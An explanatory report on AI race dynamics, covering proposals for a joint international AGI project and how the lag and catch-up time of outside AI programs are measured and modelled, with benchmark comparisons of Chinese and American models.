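# How far behind an outside AI program must be before it stops driving a race

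## Joint AI projects, outside programs and race pressure

A joint AI project is a frontier AI program that several states run together, on the understanding that none of them will run a rival one. The frontier is the highest AI capability anyone has reached at a given date, including in unreleased models. Researchers have proposed joint projects mainly to stop racing. Race pressure is the incentive to work faster or do less safety work that a developer has when it fears a rival will reach a capability first. States that share one program have no rival inside it, but states and companies that never joined can still build AI, openly or in secret. These outside programs may give the joint project a reason to hurry, and the strength of that reason depends a great deal on how far behind they are.

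Training produces an AI model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on its training examples. Anyone who copies or steals the weights can run the model. Training uses compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a follower gain some of a leader's ability without access to the leader's weights.

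### Forethought's proposal

Most plans for a joint project are vague. An exception is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which comes with a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought, the research nonprofit that published it, modelled its proposed project on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.

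The founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share sensitive information, plus countries essential to the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Other countries and large companies could buy in later. The draft treaty invites China to join this way, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to accept.

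Members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project, but the treaty text allows an exception. A member could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs) if the project approved and could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. The project could also move the threshold as algorithms improve.

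None of this binds a country that stays out, so Forethought proposes terms for non-members. A non-member would qualify for benefits if it has verifiably not tried to train above the threshold without permission and has not attacked member countries, by cyber attack or otherwise. It would then receive a share of the profits, the right to buy access to some of the project's models, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Forethought proposes cutting all other non-members out of AI-related trade.

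This is a sketch that Forethought labels as work in progress. In a footnote to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, the author says they have become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

A joint project need not include the leader. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized powers without the United States or China. By its figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Such a partnership would start well behind the outside programs. From here on, the joint project is the leader unless otherwise stated.

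Under Plan A, a proposal from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, several AI programs would agree to slow down together, whereas a joint project would replace them with a single program. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries.

### Why supporters expect less racing, and how outsiders can bring it back

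Separate AI projects may neglect safety in order to build new capabilities before their rivals. Merging them removes the competition between them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts this argument but suggests that the gain is probably smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and governments could restrain separate companies through regulation instead of merging them. Competition also sometimes pushes developers towards safety, because rivals have good reason to scrutinise each other's systems.

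The argument about outsiders is that a merged project has more chips, so it can pull further ahead of them and then slow down without losing its lead. Forethought's 2026 plan relies heavily on this argument. It would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that the project could go slowly at the crucial points. The author thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The plan would also bring AGI sooner, a drawback the author accepts.

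Speeding up now in order to slow down later only works if the project uses its lead for safety work. The 2024 note gives several reasons to doubt the strategy. China might centralise its own AI development in response, which could leave the lead unchanged or even shrink it. A single large project might be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more tempting target. A government that created the project to beat China would also struggle to explain why it was stopping when stopping mattered most. The note tentatively concludes that centralising Western development would probably intensify the race between the United States and China.

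The 2026 plan's benefits for non-members are an attempt to deal with this. Whether they would work depends on what outsiders fear. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes, in effect, a world government. A state that takes this possibility seriously may not find a share of the profits very reassuring, and has an obvious motive to keep its own program.

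A narrower ban might weaken outsiders' motive to build a competing AI program. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes giving the joint project a monopoly only on large training runs aimed at automating AI research or producing other potentially catastrophic technologies. Everyone else could build and use advanced AI for forecasting, policy analysis or negotiation. Outsiders would then have less need for their own AI industry and more to lose by upsetting the arrangement. The main weakness, acknowledged in the note, is that someone might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one through further training.

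A joint project removes some race pressure but may also create some. Which effect is larger depends on the particular outside program and how far behind it is.

### Four ways to state a distance

People usually describe how far one AI program is behind another in months. A gap in months can mean several things, and the differences matter to anyone deciding whether to hurry.

The capability gap is the difference in ability between two programs on a given date, measured on some scale. Calendar lag, also called the raw lead, is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current ability. Catch-up time is how long the follower would take to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped. The response window is catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart once it decides to respond.

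In an invented example, a set of tests scores AI programs from 0 to 100. The joint project scores 70 and an outside program scores 58, so the capability gap is 12 points. The joint project scored 58 seven months ago, so the calendar lag is 7 months. If the joint project stopped today, the outside program would need 11 months to reach 70, which is the catch-up time. The joint project would need 3 months to restart, because it would have lent its chips to other work and moved its staff to safety research. That leaves a response window of 8 months.

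Catch-up takes longer than the lag here because of diffusion, the progress a follower gets from the leader's work through publications, released models, copying or staff. The follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows, so its catch-up slows. The joint project also needs time to notice that the outside program is advancing. If that takes five months, only three of the eight months remain to decide what to do.

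In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models how long a follower would take to catch a leader that has halted, using illustrative inputs that do not measure any real country. In the main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. If it instead has as much compute as the leader and relies wholly on its own research, it closes the same six-month lag in 4.4 months. The same lag can therefore lead to very different catch-up times, some longer than the lag and some shorter.

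An official who watches only the capability gap can also miss how quickly a follower could catch up. Gan considers a pause in which both sides stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. After two years the gap is unchanged, but a follower that then secretly broke the pause would need only 5.74 months to catch up, because it would have far more compute than when the pause began.

### Overtaking and danger are separate questions

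All four measures compare two programs, so they bear on whether the outsider could overtake. They don't settle whether it could do something terrible while still behind.

A program too far behind to drive a race can still be dangerous if it crosses a dangerous capability threshold, a fixed level of ability at which an AI system can cause grave harm, whatever other systems can do. For example, a model that can walk an amateur through making a pathogen is dangerous even if better models exist. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the most advanced closed models had reportedly already passed the national-security risk thresholds at which developers must guard the weights closely. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that lag holds and developers keep publishing weights, people who have never trained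 a model may soon have abilities that the leaders were guarding a year earlier, even though the leaders would still be ahead. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to oppose such releases, which would widen the gap again.

Either question can have either answer, as these invented cases show.

| | Could cross a dangerous threshold while still behind | Could not cross one while still behind |
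|---|---|---|
| Could overtake | A large state program a few months back, with plenty of chips, when the frontier is already well past the threshold | A close rival when the whole frontier is still below the threshold: it would take the lead before it became dangerous |
| Could not overtake | A group that runs a downloaded open-weight model and has no means of training a better one | A small national program whose few chips keep it below the threshold |

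In the two cells on the left, protection against the outsider's AI is needed however long the joint project's lead. Any argument for hurrying has to be based on the cases in the top row. Someone who treats the two questions as one will tend either to race against a group that is too far behind to compete or to relax about a dangerous program because it is two years behind.

Hurrying may even make the absolute problem worse. In Gan's model, diffusion grows with the capability gap, so a leader that speeds up also makes its follower more capable. The follower can be dangerous even if it never catches up. In one scenario, the leader spends 5% of its compute on making AI more capable and 25% on safety, and never loses its lead. The chance of a catastrophe is still 41%, and 31 of those percentage points come from the follower, whose safety work Gan assumes to be half as productive as the leader's.

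A serious reply is that a leader that finishes first might be able to use its AI in a defensive intervention to neutralise the outsider's. Hurrying would then protect even against a program that was never going to overtake it. Gan's 41% figure already depends on the first arrival ending the danger from both sides, which Gan says is an assumption the model doesn't prove. Without that assumption, the figure rises to 86%. Much of the disagreement over whether to hurry is about whether such an intervention is possible.

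### The order of the assessment

Someone inside the joint project has to do this work. For a project run by the United States alone, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends a geopolitics division that tracks adversaries' AI progress, and a joint project would need something similar. Its analysts could take the questions in this order:

1. Lag. How far behind is the outside program, counting models that neither side has released?
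2. Catch-up time. How long would it need to reach the joint project's present level, and how much of that time would be left after a restart?
3. Time needed for safety. Does the safety work that the joint project wants to do fit into the time available?
4. The outsider's own behaviour. Does being behind lead the people who run the program to take more risks, or fewer?
5. Errors of perception. Does the fear rest on what the program can do, or on a mistaken belief about it?
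6. Absolute danger. Could the program cross a dangerous capability threshold without ever catching up? The analysts have to ask this even when the other answers are all reassuring.

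## Measuring how far behind an outside program is

To find an outside program's calendar lag, an analyst puts both programs' models on one capability scale and looks up when the leader first reached the follower's score. The first step is awkward because few models are run on all the same tests. The second is awkward because new models come out every few months and scores jump with each release, so the leader has usually skipped the follower's exact score.

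### From test scores to months

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale suited to measuring how far behind a program is. The index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. It uses statistics from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who answered exam questions of differing difficulty.

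Each model gets one unknown number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two: a difficulty D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

score = σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. This puts two models that were given different tests on the same scale, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers this method to a simple average because it accounts for difficulty and relies less on hand-picked weights. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150.

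The Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Epoch AI scores it at 151.6, above GPT-5, from August 2025, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.5. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4, nearly 8 points higher. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4, which is below GPT-5's score, to 159.3, almost the score of GPT-5.5 Pro. A lag estimated from a single model is therefore unreliable, and an average over many dates is safer.

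To measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available on each day since 2023 and counted the time since the leading American model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and which no Chinese model passed until May 2024. The data stop around the end of 2025.

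For open-weight models, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points between 1 January and 28 May 2026. That lag is close to half the one for Chinese models, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Much of the difference may come from how the open-weight study treated ties. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months. Epoch AI compares the four-month lag with an earlier average of three months for open models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, which suggests that the lag grew slightly.

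A rough check supports the stricter figure of six months. The frontier would rise by 16 points a year if it gained eight points every six months, and by 24 if it gained them every four. scaling01 estimates that OpenAI's best scores have risen by about 14 points a year and Anthropic's by about 18, excluding a model that Anthropic at first restricted to selected organisations. The looser four-month rule is still useful to a joint project that wants to know how close the outsider could plausibly be.

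### Why other measures give other answers

In its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. CAISI's formula is similar to Epoch AI's but simpler, because it has no slope to estimate. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ). CAISI gives equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high.

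DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. DeepSeek and CAISI disagree mostly about which tests to count. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96% for GPT-5.5. On three mathematics competitions, the two were within three percentage points of each other. The gap was wider on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles, also mostly unpublished, the scores were 46% and 79%. Because CAISI works for one side of this contest, it matters that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

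CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the Chinese company's June model to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lag about six months. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (the visible part of websites) in tests by the evaluator Arena. Earlier estimates had put China 6 to 12 months behind.

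scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3. That put it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex, which was then 5.3 months old, and GPT-5.4, which was 4.4 months old. Drawing smooth trend lines through each country's best models gave 6.1 months instead. On an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the American models just above and below Kimi K3 were only 1.2 and 1.6 months old, and trend lines gave 2.9 months. That index puts 58% of its weight on agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, and on short coding problems. It also ignores how hard each benchmark is. scaling01 regards it as a good guide to everyday usefulness and a poor one to general capability.

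| Period | Follower | Source and measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese model each day | Epoch AI, ECI | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model each day | Epoch AI, ECI | 4 on average, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, own tests | About 8 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, from DeepSeek's figures | About 2 |
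| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, own tests | About 6 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01, preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives the American lead over China as 2.7%. A percentage of a score is hard to interpret because it depends on where the scale starts. The gap between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro is about 5% of the higher ECI score. If Epoch AI had set GPT-5 at 50 points instead of 150 and kept the same spacing, the gap would be 13%. Turning a percentage into months also requires knowing how fast the leader's score has been rising, so a small percentage can mean a lag of half a year.

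### What can throw the measurement off

All these lags run from one public release to another, and developers often have a model for some time before they release it. The correction is simple:

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Each delay is the time between having the matching model and releasing it. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If the American model that matches Kimi K3 had a similar delay and Moonshot released Kimi K3 at once, a measured lag of 5.3 months would mean a true lag of about 6.7 months. If Moonshot had instead held Kimi K3 for three months and the American developer had released its model at once, the true lag would be 2.3 months. scaling01 thinks the measured lag is more likely to be too short than too long, since American companies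 test more thoroughly for safety before release, which might add a month.

A joint project knows its own delay, so it only has to estimate the outsider's. A secret outside program may have released nothing, leaving analysts no score to start from. They would have to work from indirect evidence, such as its chips and staff, with much wider error bars.

Models withheld from the public also distort measurements of the capability gap. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview at 161 points. When Anthropic announced it, the best public model was GPT-5.4 Pro, at just under 158. Counting only public models would have understated the American lead by about three points.

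Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cyber security, biology or serious mathematics. When Epoch AI ran FrontierMath, its own benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Independent testing removes only part of this bias, because most benchmarks are public and developers can train models to do well on them. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and concludes that its own figures may understate the gap.

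Distillation could have a similar effect. A model that learns from a stronger model's answers gets good at the kinds of task those answers cover, which may overlap heavily with popular benchmarks, but it may gain much less on unfamiliar problems. scaling01 found that since about autumn 2025 the fastest Chinese companies had gained points on the Artificial Analysis index more quickly than the American ones, despite having less compute, and listed distillation as one possible cause. Another is that following is easier when the leader has already shown which directions work. scaling01 also picked out the two fastest Chinese companies, which may have been lucky. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation, so there is no agreed amount to subtract for it.

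The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on cyber security. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model had to turn a known flaw in browser software into a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets the attacker run any code on the target machine, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 of the tasks on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. That would make sense if American safeguards block most answers about attacks, leaving a follower few to train on.

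CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cyber security, compared with six months overall. If distillation regularly left cyber skills behind, one would expect the cyber lag to be the longer of the two. More likely, each company has its own strengths, and the lag varies from field to field for many reasons.

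An overall lag can therefore be the wrong number for a particular decision. Someone worried about being overtaken should care most about the skills that speed up AI research. Kimi K3 was already at the frontier in one of these, writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. According to scaling01, it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the company's best public model, at this task. Researchers can use such code to run more experiments on the same chips. An analyst who reported only that Kimi K3 was five months behind would have left out evidence that bears directly on a race.

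### How the same lag can hide a larger gap

Even a perfectly measured lag is not enough to work out the size of the capability gap, because each month of lag contains more progress when the leader speeds up.

In November 2026, OpenAI released data on this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. Loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. It is also called log-perplexity, and it is the average of −log p over many pieces of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next.

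The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's own systems that the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

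Now suppose that an outside program follows the same path exactly six months behind OpenAI.

- In January 2026, the gap in loss is 0.5 × 0.022 = 0.011.
- In May 2026, three months of the lag fall on each side of the change, and the gap is 0.25 × 0.022 + 0.25 × 0.156 = about 0.045.
- From August 2026, the whole lag falls after the change, and the gap is 0.5 × 0.156 = 0.078.

The lag stays at six months throughout, but the gap in loss has grown sevenfold. At its old pace, OpenAI would have needed about three and a half years to reduce its loss by 0.078.

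That factor of seven may be a poor guide to later years. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) comments on METR's analysis and argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then saw the gains from two years of research arrive at once. If so, the line is steep partly because of delayed gains. The gap that opened during 2026 would still be real, but projecting the same rate into 2027 would be a mistake.

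Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Those two models are about 28 points apart on the ECI. At the end of 2025, an outsider with a pretrained model as good as GPT-4's would have looked almost level with OpenAI on loss, but far behind on nearly anything a user could ask for. Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and stressed the same limitation. Loss is even harder to compare between companies, because they train on different data and their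 models split text into different pieces.

The broader indices did not show the same break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) covers a METR note on why. METR tentatively hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

On the ECI, the last clear acceleration of the whole frontier was earlier and smaller. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024 and estimates that the pace rose by 90%. If the frontier now gains about 14 points a year, a program six months behind trails by about 7 points. At the pace before April 2024, it would have trailed by fewer than 4.

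The number of points in a six-month lag also depends on which company leads. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a later speed-up at Anthropic, on Anthropic's version of the index. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic may simply have had the same jump that OpenAI had in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. With Mythos Preview included, scaling01 puts Anthropic's recent pace at 25 points a year, so a six-month lag at that pace is more than 12 points.

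Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four measures and found a speed-up in three. The fourth, which showed none, came from a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. So a six-month lag may mean the same gap as before, twice the gap or seven times the gap, depending on the measure. For a joint project, the ECI is probably the better default because it covers finished models. Loss can serve as an early warning that the next generation may be further apart.

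Slowing down causes the opposite problem, which a joint project is likely to face because its members want to be able to slow down. Suppose the project stops improving its AI, and a follower six months behind keeps improving at the pace the project did. The capability gap shrinks every month. But the calendar lag, counted from the date the project first reached the follower's current score, is still six months on the day the follower catches up.

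## Estimating how long an outside program would need to catch up

An outside program advances through its own research and through diffusion. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan derives a formula that combines the two to estimate how long the program would take to catch up with a leader that stops.

### From a gap to a time

Let G be the capability gap in points. Let a be the speed of the follower's own research in points per month, and let δ be the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Then

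follower's speed = a + δG.

Once the leader halts, nothing widens the gap any more, so it shrinks at exactly this speed. Own research removes the same number of points every month, while diffusion removes a fixed share of whatever is left. If the gap was G₀ when the leader halted, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower has caught up when this reaches zero. Solving for t gives

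catch-up time = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a).

The term δG₀/a compares diffusion with own research at the moment of the halt. Call it u. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, it was moving at a + δG₀ points a month, so its calendar lag was G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag leaves an expression that depends only on u:

catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

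With no diffusion the ratio is 1, and it rises as diffusion supplies more of the follower's progress.

Suppose the leader has been gaining 2 points a month and the follower is 12 points behind, which is a lag of six months. For the catch-up time to be twelve months, the ratio has to be 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. That makes δ about 13.3% a month and a about 0.41 points a month. The follower's year then goes like this:

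| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left (points) | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.41 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |

After six months, the follower is still 3.7 points behind, and it needs another six months to catch up. At its old speed of 2 points a month, it would have caught up in the first six months.

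The same numbers suggest that sprinting to widen the gap is a poor way to gain time. Doubling the gap from 12 points to 24 would lengthen the catch-up time by only 4.4 months, from 12 to 16.4, because diffusion grows with the gap. The leader would need at least six months to add those 12 points, even if the follower made no progress.

### Where the twelve months come from

The twelve months in Gan's model come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 that the team drew up in less than a week. The team thought the American lead over China was about 4 to 8 months, and estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both figures are judgements. The first fits reasonably well with the lags that Epoch AI, CAISI and others have measured. Because no leader has ever halted, nobody has been able to measure the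 second.

Gan worked backwards from these two judgements to estimate how much of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion. With a twelve-month catch-up, a four-month lag implies 94%, a six-month lag 80%, and an eight-month lag 58%. The model's estimate of how much Chinese progress comes from American work therefore depends heavily on a guess about the lag.

Gan's main calculations use a fuller version in which the follower's own research speeds up. Compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so each side's research capacity doubles every year. More capable AI also makes research faster. In this version, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap a month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. With those figures, the simple formula would give a catch-up time of about 16 months, but the follower's accelerating research brings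 it back down to 12.

The fuller version also starts at a particular moment, when the leader has just built an AI that automates machine learning engineering. AI Futures Project calls this milestone the Automated Coder, and its members' median forecasts for it range from 2027 to 2030. From there, full-speed development would take another 18 months to reach AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. The 18-month figure is also a judgement, which AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example".

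### A follower with more chips

Two followers can both be six months behind the leader for different reasons. If one relies mainly on the leader's work and the other does its own research on its own chips, the second will hardly slow down when the leader stops.

Gan works out the extreme case, a follower with no diffusion at all. If it is L months behind and its research capacity is a fraction κ of the leader's, then

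catch-up time = 12 × log₂(1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12)) / κ).

The twelves in the formula reflect research capacity doubling every twelve months. For a six-month lag (L = 6), the part in the inner brackets is 0.293. A follower with as much compute as the leader has κ = 1 and needs 12 × log₂(1.293), or 4.4 months, to catch up. This is shorter than its lag because the leader had fewer chips when it did the same research. A follower with half the leader's compute has κ = 0.71 and needs exactly six months.

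Gan also varies the mix between these extremes, keeping the lag at six months and the follower's initial speed the same except in the last row. The third column here uses the square-root rule to convert research speed into compute.

| Initial progress from diffusion | Own research speed, relative to the leader's | Share of the leader's compute that would give this speed | Catch-up time in months |
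|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 1.7% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | About 7% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | About 18% | 7.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 50% | 6.0 |
| None | 1.00 | 100% | 4.4 |

The baseline follower, in the top row, is surprisingly weak. It needs twelve months to catch up and does only as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute. The largest real outside programs have far more compute than that. China has about a fifth as much AI compute as the United States, according to figures from Abecassis and colleagues. If the square-root rule were right about how much a follower's chips are worth, twelve months would overestimate the time a program of that size needs.

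How much compute each project has matters more than how much its country has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written to defend the team's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10% of the world's advanced chips and DeepSeek barely 1%. In *AI 2027*, China pools most of its chips in one national project with about 10% of the world total, while the leading American developer has 15 to 20%. Pooling on that scale would move an outsider from near the top of the table to around the six-month row. A joint project would pool its members' chips too, which would restore much of the advantage, but an analyst who compares today's companies could miss how fast the ratio can change.

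The joint project can also lengthen the catch-up time. In the simple formula, cutting either the follower's own research or diffusion by 10% adds about 0.6 months to the baseline of twelve. In Gan's full model, halving diffusion raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Export controls on chips slow the follower's research, while better security and fewer published methods reduce diffusion.

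These estimates don't cover theft of a finished model. The formula assumes slow, steady diffusion, but a follower that copies the leader's weights closes the whole gap at once, so a long estimated catch-up time means little if the follower can steal them. According to AI Futures Project, American companies in August 2026 were far from being able to keep out a determined state, so China might get superhuman AI right after the United States did.

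### How developers with little compute keep up

Gan's a and δ cover many activities. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines them for developers with about a tenth of the compute of the leading ones. This handicap is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A developer in this position can invent better methods than the leader, copy the leader's methods, or train on the output of the leader's models. Only invention can take it past the leader. Epoch AI also asks whether each approach helps the poorer developer more than the richer one, because a method that makes both twice as efficient does not narrow a tenfold gap.

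Epoch AI guesses that developers with little compute find new methods more slowly than the leaders, if there is any difference. Testing ideas takes compute, and AI developers spend most of theirs on experiments. The leaders also pay better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice what they would at DeepSeek, even allowing for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI came up with many of the biggest advances, including models that reason at length before answering. But scarcity does encourage invention. DeepSeek has produced several well-known ways of saving compute, and a company with small training runs loses less if a risky idea fails.

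Copying can be quick. A small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed within months, some of them using several times less training compute. But even a company that understood a new method on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could learn everything they needed by copying. Leaders copy too, particularly from open-weight models. Gan's formula includes diffusion only from leader to follower, which does not matter when the leader has halted but slightly underestimates the progress of a leader that is still advancing.

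Epoch AI thinks distillation helps the most, perhaps as much as having several times more compute. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of the method, so it contributed at most a factor of six. Distillation also needs little data. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

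Distillation has limits as a way to catch up. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 72.6%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9%. A follower that can only run small models loses much of what it copies. Leaders can also keep their best models private. And a model that reasons well usually needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning, which the follower has to pay for.

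Epoch AI concludes that these methods probably cannot make up for having a tenth of the compute, and it expects the gap between American and Chinese AI not to narrow much in the two to three years after April 2026. It describes its evidence as limited.

Epoch AI doesn't turn this into a catch-up time, but Gan's table allows a rough estimate. By the square-root rule, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has about 0.32 times its research speed. That falls between the table's rows for 0.27 and 0.42, so a follower six months behind would need roughly eight or nine months. This assumes the follower uses each chip as well as the leader does. Epoch AI's points about pay and talent suggest it may not, in which case it would need longer.

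A second rough calculation gives a slightly longer estimate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares models from two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models trained with more compute could complete longer tasks, and the relationship was about the same in both families, which supports the idea that compute drives ability. The paper also estimates that a year of algorithmic progress is worth about a 3.5-fold increase in compute. If a follower's compute also quadruples every year, as Gan assumes, its effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, and it would make up a tenfold shortfall in about ten and a half months. This estimate leaves out distillation, which would shorten the time. It also assumes that algorithms keep improving at the usual rate after the leader has stopped contributing. If they improve more slowly, catching up would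 take longer.

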